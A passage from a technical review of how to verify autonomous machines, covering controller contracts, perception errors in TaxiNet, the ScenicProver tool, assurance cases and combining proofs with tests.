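Takayama and colleagues tested their design on a simulated energy store with a battery, which supplies energy over long periods, and a supercapacitor, which can react quickly but stores little energy. For safety, the voltage has to stay between 380 and 420 volts, and the currents have to stay within their limits. For liveness, the battery has to reach a charge of 5 ampere-seconds and stay close to it. Every half second, the planner looks 10 seconds ahead and chooses a new battery current.

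The simulated load rose to 5 amperes within 0.3 seconds and oscillated. The voltage stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 volts, and the battery reached its target after about 3.8 seconds.

The timing condition was conservative. The calculated settling time was 0.43 seconds, just below the half-second interval, but in the simulation the voltage settled in about 0.23 seconds. The team explains that the controller cancels the known part of the load in advance, and the calculation doesn't fully account for this. To satisfy the condition, the team made the controller four times as fast, which required a supercapacitor whose current can change by up to 720 amperes per second. A tighter calculation might have allowed cheaper hardware.

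In another respect the calculation isn't strict enough. The contract uses a voltage tolerance of 0.013 volts, but the 0.43 seconds is the time after which a combined measure of the voltage error and its rate of change is below 4.82. The calculation also uses an overshoot factor of 29.2, which the team fitted to one simulated run. With the printed controller settings, the factor has to be about 70 to cover every starting error. The same formula then gives about 0.48 seconds, which only just meets the condition. The voltage did reach the tighter tolerance in time in the simulation, so the design probably works, but that step hasn't been proved.

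The planner also predicts the battery's charge much more accurately than the supercapacitor's. At each step, its error is about 0.06 ampere-seconds for the battery and 1.75 for the supercapacitor, which absorbs whatever the planner didn't predict. The planner can allow for the battery's error by staying 1.2 ampere-seconds inside the charge limits. The supercapacitor's errors add up too quickly for this, so the team treats its charge limits as goals and doesn't guarantee them.

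### Which of the four approaches fits which machine

A single model of decisions and motion handles feedback most directly. Proving its loop invariant is already an induction over decisions, and the cruise control proof includes the reaction time. The model also allows a new decision before the machine has settled, which is essential for a car that has to brake in the middle of a manoeuvre. This approach is best for machines with simple decisions and strict safety requirements, and less helpful for showing that a machine with a complicated planner completes its task.

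Contracts with an error bound are the best choice for preserving guarantees under feedback and different speeds, if engineers have good equations for the controlled machine. The contract by Takayama and colleagues suits slow planners whose targets stay constant for a while, as in energy systems. A vehicle that follows a moving plan may never settle, so a bound that holds at every moment, like FaSTrack's, suits it better. RCL contracts can't yet handle either case.

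The methods for checking an agent's beliefs and choices, including the platoon theorem, can't calculate a tracking error because they don't model motion. But they can show that an agent gives only permitted commands and waits long enough between them. If control engineers supply the error bound and the settling time, these checks could be enough for a satellite that chooses between a few manoeuvres and lets each one finish.

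Run-time guarding, as in Simplex, can keep the machine safe despite feedback, even when nobody can verify the planner. Replacing the shield with a reference governor isn't enough to guarantee liveness, meaning that the machine eventually reaches its goal. The governor can keep the controller's behaviour predictable, but a neural-network planner has no explicit prediction model, and there is no proof that it would reach the goal even if its predictions were accurate.

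## Whether the decision layer's beliefs match the world

A robot that stays within 20 centimetres of its planned path can still hit a wall if it is wrong about where it is. All four approaches to joining the layers rest on a premise of the form

□(B safe → safe)

The premise is that whenever the system believes it is safe, it is safe. Researchers who check an agent's beliefs state this premise explicitly, as in the rescue robot's assumption about its sensor. A hybrid program has no beliefs, but its controller tests the true distance, so whoever builds the real controller has to assume that the measured distance is close enough to the true one. Contracts make the premise part of what a perception component guarantees, but someone still has to show that the component meets that guarantee. A run-time guard does not use the decision layer's beliefs, but it relies on its own sensors, which can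 be just as wrong.

If the belief comes from a simple switch or a radio message, engineers can often make the premise nearly certain. If it comes from a camera and a neural network, the premise is at best probable, because nobody can list every image the camera will produce or define mathematically which of them show a pedestrian. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the consensus view of an IEEE working group whose members include Dennis and Fisher. The paper says it isn't clear how to verify that a system's internal picture of its surroundings is correct.

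### Three ways for "safe" to be false

In the cruise control example, when both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the follower may accelerate only if the gap is more than about 55 metres. The belief "safe" can be false for three reasons.

The measurement may be wrong. If the gap is 50 metres and the network estimates 58, the car's decision layer holds the belief "safe" even if all the other software works correctly.

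The translation from number to statement may be wrong. The misprinted cruise control inequality would cause this kind of failure. Zheng and colleagues give other examples, such as a pedestrian missing from the system's list of objects, or an uncertain relation between two objects that the software records as a fact. If a separate program does the translation, engineers can verify it like any other program. A network trained to go straight from an image to "safe" combines measurement and translation, which makes it hard to tell which one failed.

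The statement may also be true when the system produces it but out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the gap is 56 metres, so "safe" is correct, but the statement takes half a second to reach the agent. The follower then accelerates for another half second, as the rule allows. If the leader began braking fully at the moment of measurement, the follower hits it at about 14.5 metres per second (52 kilometres per hour). With a total delay of one second, the rule would have required a gap of 77 metres. To prevent such collisions, engineers can include the age of the statement in the reaction time ε, or give each statement an expiry time.

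### How uncertain premises add up

Suppose a decision turns out well only if sensing and action both succeed, and each succeeds 98% of the time. Dennis and colleagues used these figures to illustrate the probabilistic theorems they would like to have. If the failures are independent, a decision succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and the chance of 50 decisions without a failure is 0.9604⁵⁰, or about 13%.

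Engineers who don't know whether the failures are independent can still add up the failure rates, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. For one decision, this guarantees at least a 96% chance of no failure, almost the same as before. For n decisions, it guarantees only 1 − 0.04n, which reaches zero at 25 decisions.

| Decisions | No failure, if failures are independent | No failure, guaranteed without independence | No failure, if all failures fall in the same journeys |
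|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% | 98% |
| 25 | 36% | 0% | 98% |
| 50 | 13% | 0% | 98% |

The last column describes a robot that works perfectly on 98% of its journeys and fails at every decision on the other 2%, perhaps because its lens and wheels are covered in mud. Errors that occur together make a journey without failures more likely but make the bad journeys much worse. A single wrong reading is often harmless because the next one corrects it, but ten in a row are much more dangerous. If errors are independent, the chance that ten particular readings are all wrong is about 1 in 10¹⁷, but with the muddy lens it is 2%.

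Correlated errors also weaken the case for a second sensor. Two cameras that are each wrong 2% of the time are both wrong 0.04% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 2% of the time if fog causes the errors in both.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated how perception errors affect a whole autonomous system. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller uses the estimates to steer.

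The team replaced the camera and network with a table of how often TaxiNet makes each mistake, based on 11,108 images. In 7,035 of them, the plane was pointing roughly straight ahead. TaxiNet classified 67.5% of these correctly, 30.4% as turned left and 2.1% as turned right. At each step, the model picks a heading estimate at random with these probabilities, and it picks a position estimate the same way. The team combined this model with simple models of the controller and the plane, and PRISM then calculated the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. This took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, and the size of the network does not affect the time.

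The model is small enough that a reader can trace one failure by hand. The plane starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The controller has about a 27% chance of turning it right, mostly because TaxiNet classifies it as turned left. If that happens, the plane is to the right of the centreline and pointing right. There is then about a 3.7% chance that further errors make the controller turn it right again, which takes it past the limit. The chance of failing this way in the first two steps is therefore about 1%.

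This calculation treats the second image as unrelated to the first. If a shadow caused the wrong heading and is still there at the next step, TaxiNet may well repeat the mistake. If it always did, the 1% would become about 9%.

The same issue affects a run-time check the team added. The check looks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors, and 82.1% of the images pass it. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. On the images that pass, TaxiNet gets the heading right 76% of the time instead of 70%. In the model, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million. But if low sun caused the first failure, it will probably still be present for the next nine images.

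Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent and representative samples, and that the conditions producing them do not change over time. The error rates are estimated from a limited number of images. The team calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, but couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours.

### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much a shared condition can matter. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and made a separate table of errors for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

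They then calculated the chance of an error over two periods of 20 steps each. An error means that the plane strays too far from the centreline or turns too far. The results are for the worst case in which the plane has at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

| Light in the two periods | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
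| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model is like the one from 2023. It mixes bright and dark images at every step, as if the light could change from one step to the next. Its estimate of 30.7% is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers literally, because the model of the plane is coarse, but the difference between the conditions is too large to ignore.

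They also have a rule for when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. Let φ be a requirement on where the plane is likely to be at the start of a period. Suppose that for every start that meets φ, and in every condition on the list:

- the chance of an error during the period is at most ε
- if no error occurs, φ holds again at the end

Then the chance of an error in k periods, in any order, is at most

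1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The periods don't have to be independent, even though the formula looks like the one for independent failures, because the limit ε applies to every start that meets φ, including the one the previous period ends in. For bright periods alone, the team proved the rule's conditions with ε = 0.01, which limits the probability of failure to 9.6% over ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they needed ε = 0.306, which raises the limit to 84% over five periods.

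The rule doesn't cover snow if snow isn't on the list. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways real operation can differ from the data. The controller may steer the machine into positions that were rare in the data. Using a separate error rate for each position, as the taxiing models do, protects against this. The surroundings may also change, and engineers can only partly protect against that.

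Engineers can allow for such changes by giving each error rate as a range instead of a single number. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) takes this approach because earlier guarantees depended on rigid assumptions, such as a single known distribution. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) goes further by allowing TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and working out what the network would have to get right for the plane to be safe. This needs no error rates, but if the network doesn't meet that requirement, the analysis doesn't show how likely an accident is.

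### Covering every image from a simulated camera

Another approach keeps the real network and replaces only the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small network to draw what the camera would see from a given position. Its other inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a fixed range. The verifier must show that the car is safe for every combination of conditions within those ranges, even if the conditions change at every step, so the proof doesn't need errors to be independent. It does assume that the small network can draw every image the real camera would produce.

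In their main test, a car had to stop before a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. For greyscale images, they used an existing artificial camera to compare their verifier with an earlier one by Cai and colleagues.

| Images and verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
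| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

This is a big improvement, and the team hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells. Most of the many unsafe cells aren't due to the network, because even full braking can't stop the car in time from about 31% of the starting states.

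The colour result is for a simpler network than the one in the original benchmark. A network of the original type and size estimated distances with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler one. But in about ten GPU-hours, the team could prove only 10 cells safe with it, while they proved 120 safe with the simpler network. For now, engineers may have to choose between a more accurate network and one they can verify.

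Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the artificial camera and that no formal result connects it to a real one. They trained and tested it on simulated images. Its colour images scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.49 for the earlier artificial camera. The closer match makes the guarantees more relevant to the simulated road, but it doesn't show that they cover every real image.

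### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs, tests and assumptions into one probability for the whole machine. It builds on Scenic, a language for describing a range of scenes and how likely each one is. Scenic picks scenes at random, varying details such as the weather or the width of the car in front, and a simulator runs them.

Engineers write a contract for each component in temporal logic. A contract can refer to the true state of the simulated world, so it can require, for example, that the estimated distance stay within 10 centimetres of the true distance. A computer can then test the premise that the decision layer's beliefs match the world.

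The tool gives each contract a probability p and a confidence c. In a randomly chosen run, the contract holds with probability at least p. The confidence describes how reliable the method for calculating p is. If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with c = 99.9%, the calculated p would be too high in at most 0.1% of the repetitions. The evidence can come from three sources:

- **Proof:** if the theorem prover Lean accepts a proof of the contract, p is 1.
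- **Tests:** the tool simulates n independent runs, counts the successes and calculates p with a standard statistical formula. If all the runs succeed, p = (1 − c)^(1/n).
- **Assumption:** the user enters p and c, for example from a manufacturer's specification.

To combine two contracts, the tool uses p₁ + p₂ − 1, which again adds the failure rates. The result holds however the components' failures are correlated. It also holds when errors persist from one moment to the next, because p describes a whole run rather than a single decision. The combined confidence is c₁c₂, which assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

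#### Emergency braking

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front, at speeds of up to 5.4 metres per second. It has three distance sensors. The radar is accurate if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no accuracy guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings.

If the radar and laser readings are both within 10 centimetres of the truth, so is the median of the three readings, whatever the camera reports. The median is either one of those two readings or a camera reading that lies between them, which must also be within 10 centimetres. The team proved this in Lean. The proof covers the 35% of scenes with a wide car and clear weather, so they could spend all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%.

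The printed formula for the median is wrong because it compares the first and second readings twice and never compares the first with the third. Readings of 10, 30 and 10 metres therefore give 30 instead of 10. The result is still accurate whenever the first two readings are, and the proof needs only this if those readings come from the radar and laser. However, proving a property of this formula does not prove it for a true median.

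In simulation, 3,446 runs met the accuracy contract and 197 broke it. The tool also counted 1,876 scenes as successes because the proof covered them. These counts imply that perception meets the contract with a probability of at least 95.59%. The team assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs, so the lower bound for the whole car is 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%, with a confidence of 99.8%. Without the proof, the same amount of simulation gave 91.55%.

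The details printed in the paper show that the 91.55% baseline also tested only the accuracy of perception and then added the same assumption about the brakes, although the paper presents it as a test of the whole car. A run with one inaccurate reading counts as a failure even if the car never gets too close. A test that measured the distance between the cars might therefore have given a better result than either.

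The 94.59% figure means the car could get too close in up to 5.41% of simulated runs, which would be unacceptable on a real road. The 99.8% figure is not the probability that the car is safe.

#### A drone in the wind

The second case study compares the method with a test of the whole machine. A simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but move closer when it is too far away. The specifications for its sensors and motors apply in good satellite reception and moderate wind, conditions found together in 53% of the scenes. The team used these specifications to prove that the drone meets its contract in those scenes.

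In eight hours, the whole-system test completed 1,752 runs without a failure. With c = 99.9%, the formula gives 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61%. The combined method counted 1,980 scenes as successes without simulating them, and simulated 1,738 runs from the other 47% of scenes, also without a failure. With 3,718 successes, the same formula gives 99.81%. The improvement comes entirely from the 1,980 scenes that weren't simulated, and counting them as successes depends on specifications that the team assumed but didn't test.

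The team wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generated the statements to be proved, and Lean checked the proofs, just as KeYmaera X checked the proofs that GPT-5 wrote.

#### From simulated scenes to real ones

The probabilities from Vin and colleagues also depend on the mix of scenes in the Scenic program. For scenes without a proof, the tests guarantee accurate perception in only 93.34% of runs. If it rained or snowed all winter, no scene would have a proof, and the result for the whole car would fall from 94.59% to 92.34%. Even the lower figure holds only if the simulated rain is realistic.

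The case studies contain no neural network for perception. The car's simulated camera, for example, outputs the true distance plus a little random noise. The method could work with a real network, because it can test a component without knowing how it works, but the team hasn't yet demonstrated it on one. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Verifying the translation into symbols

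In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed that engineers separately verify the translation between a network's output and the decision layer's statements. Engineers would specify what each translation must preserve, such as the objects, their positions, the time of measurement and the uncertainty.

Suppose a gap to the car in front is safe only if it is more than 55 metres, and a network estimates the gap as 60 metres, give or take 6. A translation that keeps only the number 60 produces "safe". A translation that preserves the uncertainty checks the whole range and doesn't produce "safe", because the gap could be 54 metres. Engineers could prove that a program never adds "safe" unless the entire range passes the test.

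Under the proposal, each statement, such as "the lane is clear", would also come with its source, its uncertainty, how long it stays valid and the conditions under which the network is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, the perception component should report "unknown". The agent could use the validity period to reject expired statements.

Parts of this already exist. Researchers can verify some neural networks for a specified set of inputs, and they have verified neural controllers together with a model of the vehicle, including for emergency braking. The separate error tables for bright and dark taxiways describe how a network's reliability depends on conditions. A drone-landing system called NeuroSymLand turns camera output into statements with probabilities and uses them to decide whether landing is safe. It shows that such a translation can work in practice, but it does not prove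 that the translation preserves everything the safety argument depends on.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built the complete system. The open problems they list are developing a theory of which properties survive the translation, tracking uncertainty through several components, and checking that different sensors agree. The most realistic early results are probably proofs about small translation programs, like the one for "safe". Such a proof can't show that the network detected a pedestrian in the first place. Where nobody can prove the connection to the physical world, Zheng and colleagues expect engineers to keep relying on tests.

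## What a mixture of proofs, tests and reviews establishes

Few machines have the same kind of evidence for every component. For the nuclear waste robot, engineers model-checked the agent, tested navigation in 47 runs and reviewed the localisation code. They still have to work out what these results together let them claim about the whole machine.

The strength of combined evidence depends on whether the pieces cover different components or test the same claim. If the machine needs several components and each has its own evidence, the doubts add up, and the whole is usually less certain than the weakest piece. Independent methods that test the same claim can make up for one another's weaknesses, so together they can provide more certainty than any one of them alone.

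### An assurance case for a delivery robot

An assurance case shows which of these situations applies. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the components of an assurance case, including claims, evidence, arguments that connect them, and defeaters, which record doubts and objections.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside an office building at night. Its agent orders one short move at a time. The main claim is that the robot never drives into anything, and it rests on four smaller claims:

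| Claim | Evidence | Link from evidence to claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision:** the agent orders a move only when it believes "clear" | Program model checking | Deduction, plus the judgement that the check included every possible input |
| **Perception:** when the agent believes "clear", the next 2 metres of the robot's path are free | Tests of the scanner and the abstraction layer | Statistics, plus the judgement that the test scenes resemble the building |
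| **Motion:** the robot moves only when ordered, and each order takes it at most 1.5 metres along its path before it stops | A proof about a model of the motors and brakes | Deduction, plus the judgement that the model fits the robot |
| **Site:** nothing else in the building moves at night | A review of the building's routines | Judgement |

The main claim follows from these four premises by deduction alone. The robot moves only when the agent orders it to, and the agent gives that order only when it believes "clear", so the next 2 metres are free. The robot covers at most 1.5 metres and nothing enters its path, so it hits nothing. An automatic prover could check this deduction, but that wouldn't make the premises any more certain.

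Suppose the engineers are 99% confident in the decision claim, 95% in perception, 98% in motion and 90% in the site. These figures describe how strongly they believe each claim, not how often the robot succeeds. Their confidence that all four claims are true can be at most 90%, the lowest of the four figures. It must be at least 82%, because the doubts add up to 18%, and it is about 83% if the doubts are independent. A flawless proof about the agent would remove only the doubt about the decision claim, adding about one percentage point. Reducing the doubt about the site, for example by locking the doors at night, would probably help more.

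The main claim could still be true if one of the four were false, for example if a cleaner came in but stayed out of the robot's way. Tests of the whole robot might therefore justify more confidence than this argument does.

Engineers can locate doubts about a claim by looking for defeaters, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides into two kinds. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a test in which the scanner missed a glass door. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that every test took place with the blinds closed.

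*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one way to turn the list of defeaters into a score, written 8|10 if engineers have resolved eight of ten. But the score doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a missed glass door matters much more than an unclear sentence in the manual. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a widely discussed framework for assurance cases, argue that no single measure can express confidence.

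### A proof and a test of the same claim

Engineers can sometimes support one claim in two separate ways. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much this increases confidence in the claim. Their example claim is that a plant's safety program fails less than once per 1,000 times it is needed. If the program handles 4,603 test cases without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident in the claim.

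This assumes that the test cases represent real use and are independent of one another. Suppose the engineers are only 99% sure of that, and cautiously treat the claim as false if the assumption is false. Their doubt about the claim then roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce this doubt below 1%, because they don't remove the doubt about the assumption.

A proof that the program meets its specification has a different weakness, which is that the specification may not describe what the engineers wanted. In another example, the doubt is 19% after the tests alone and 10% after the proof alone. If the assumptions behind the two are independent, the claim can be false only if both let the engineers down:

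0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019

Their confidence is therefore 98.1%, compared with 81% from the tests and 90% from the proof.

Independence makes a large difference here. If the assumptions behind the tests and the proof are always false together, the same calculation gives 90%, no better than the proof alone. This could happen if someone misunderstands what the program should do and the mistake affects both the specification and the test oracle, which is used to check whether each test result is correct.

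In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) model the dependence between errors in the specification and errors in the oracle. In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, whereas it would be 4% if they were independent. The remaining doubt about the program is 12% after a successful proof, 7.4% after successful tests and 6.2% after both. Simply multiplying 12% by 7.4% would give 0.9%, which is far too optimistic.

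If errors in the specification and errors in the test oracle are very strongly linked, a successful proof can even reduce confidence slightly. In the model, a program always passes a check against a wrong specification but may fail a check against a correct one. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the specification is wrong. Because of the link, it is also evidence that the oracle is wrong, which makes the test results less convincing. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier show more generally that more varied evidence doesn't always give stronger support, and that the exceptions are more common than earlier work suggested.

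A failed test is easier to interpret. If the proof was supposed to rule out that kind of fault, a single failure refutes it. The statistical claim may still hold, because one failure and 6,635 successes give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

For the delivery robot, one team could write the specification for "clear" while another, working only from the original requirements, decides what counts as a failed test. Both teams could still make the same mistake, but it would be less likely.

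### Corroborative verification

Engineers can also use different methods to find mistakes in one another. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) presents a procedure in which engineers check the same requirement with a formal model, a simulator and experiments on the real robot. The formal model covers the most runs and the experiments are the most realistic, with the simulator in between on both. If the results disagree, the engineers look for an error in a model, the wording of a requirement or a tool, then correct it and check again.

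The team tried this on BERT 2, a robot that helps a person assemble a table by handing over a table leg. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The team set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. These were the results, in order:

| Method | Successful handovers |
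|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% |
| First simulator | 80 of 100 |
| Experiments with ten people | 88 of 100 |
| Revised simulator | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Revised formal model | 88.0% |

The first formal model didn't allow for the robot dropping the leg. The first simulator did, but it made the robot drop the leg far too often. When the team tested the real hand separately, the hand dropped the leg only 3 times in 100. In the experiments with people, the robot dropped the leg twice, missed the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times.

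The team put these sensor error rates into the formal model, but it still predicted almost 100% success because a modelled sensor could keep taking new readings until one was right, while the measured rates were for whole handovers. When the team limited each sensor to one reading per handover, the prediction fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped legs reduced it to 88.2%, and also adding a rare software crash reduced it to 88.0%.

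The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The revised formal model essentially multiplies success rates taken from the experiments and the simulator:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The team had also tuned the simulator to match the experiments, so neither result independently confirms the 88%. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy and that the experiments alone would have given a similar figure, but they argue that the agreement increases confidence. A better test would be to predict the success rate for a new group of people and then run the experiment.

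The 100 experiments are still useful by themselves. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably between 80% and 93%, so the robot meets the laboratory target but not the factory one.

The disagreements were more informative than the final agreement. The software crash occurred once in 500 simulated handovers and never in the experiments. The robot also broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 experiments and 63 of 500 simulations. The formal model could not reveal these violations because it did not include speed.

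Another disagreement came from the wording of a requirement. The robot had to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready. It failed to do so in 10 of 98 experiments, but the simulator reported no failures. The simulator's checker counted a person as ready only if the sensor readings indicated it, so it tested whether the robot acted on those readings and could not detect errors in them, as the experiments could.

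If the methods still disagree after several revisions, Webster and colleagues suggest using the lowest figure. Estimates of 92%, 93% and 98% would support a claim of at least 92%. But that claim is correct only if at least one method doesn't overestimate the true figure.

In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed a mixture of proofs, simulation and practical tests. Fisher still recommended this mixture in a 2021 talk of the same title, but warned that every probabilistic model of the real world is wrong by an unknown amount, so evidence from such models is weak.

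### Matching the evidence to the kind of decision

The certification framework that Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2020 divides an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer is the control layer, and the other two make up the decision layer. The rules layer covers normal situations, and the principles layer covers situations in which the rules don't help or the system may have to break them.

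| Layer | Example in an aircraft | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Theorem proving, model checking of hybrid or simplified models, run-time monitoring, testing |
| Rules | Rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic inspection of the code, run-time monitoring, testing |
| Principles | A pilot's judgement in an emergency | Program model checking of a rational agent, run-time monitoring of ethical choices |

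Suppose a drone is about to crash and can come down only among people or in a closed, unpopulated area that the rules forbid it to enter. It should enter the closed area and tell air traffic control. If an agent explicitly ranks its options, engineers can verify that it puts people first. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer, and they describe work on verifying it as at an early stage.

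Proofs and tests can cover only requirements that somebody has written down. To find these requirements, Fisher and colleagues suggest looking at how authorities license people who do the same job. For a pilot's job, simulated tasks would replace the tests of physical skill. Engineers would test the software's knowledge in realistic scenarios or verify it formally, because software could store the answers to a written exam without being able to use them.

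They would also have to list what examiners take for granted in a human pilot. A pilot would notice that a wing had come off, but software needs an explicit requirement to treat this as a fault and to stop planning manoeuvres that need two wings. An assurance case could look complete without that requirement.

### What standards accept as evidence

Safety standards have long accepted a mixture of evidence. According to Fisher and colleagues, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods for all but the lowest safety level. The European railway standard EN 50128 highly recommends automatic inspection of all safety-relevant code. For aircraft software, DO-333 explains how formal methods can help meet the usual certification objectives.

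Some standards and regulators have also used two arguments for the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, which combines a logical proof with statistical testing. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used one argument based on how the developers had produced its protection software and another based on tests and analysis of the finished program. Littlewood and Wright add that the British nuclear industry would not accept software that failed a test, even if it still met the statistical requirement.

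These examples combine evidence about one program and don't show how to combine a proof about a decision layer with tests of a control layer. In their 2020 review, Fisher and colleagues found that most standards said little or nothing about autonomy, and they listed turning verification results into a convincing argument for regulators as an open challenge. Some of these standards have since been revised or replaced.

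UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case (an assurance case about safety) and largely lets developers choose their technical methods. A composed guarantee can be one step in such a case, but the developer has to defend every assumption behind it. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 comes closer to recognising one kind of composed guarantee, because it sets out when a trustworthy guard can limit the behaviour of an unverified function.

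An assessor would also have to decide whether the hazard list is complete. Fisher and colleagues point out that current approaches usually assume engineers can identify a finite set of hazards in advance and that this set won't change. That assumption is reasonable for the parcel robot in its locked building, but much less so for a household robot that learns new tasks from its owner.

### Problems without a general solution

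In their 2024 paper, Leahy and colleagues identify the boundary between components as one of the unsolved problems. For example, if a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian, one component has to detect the pedestrian in sensor signals, another has to decide to stop, and another has to carry out the stop. Each component's requirements refer to different things, so it isn't obvious how to connect them.

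Working down from the goal is similarly difficult. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Engineers would need about three million hours without an accident to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, and the vehicles would be on the road unverified in the meantime. Engineers therefore derive separate requirements for the sensors, the decisions and the controls. Leahy and colleagues say more research is needed on how to show that such a set of requirements is correct and complete.

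Verifying decisions made by large, opaque AI components also remains unsolved, partly because engineers' assumptions about the data will very likely be wrong. Run-time monitors can detect some of the resulting problems, but they don't determine the right response, which someone still has to specify and verify. If a car's brakes weaken, for example, the car could brake earlier, avoid difficult roads or stop driving altogether.

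Evidence can also become outdated, for example when the delivery robot gets a new scanner or learns to recognise obstacles differently. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a machine could track its assurance case, work out which evidence a change has weakened and warn its users. It might also run new simulations to update its verification, but engineers would then have to verify the program that does this.
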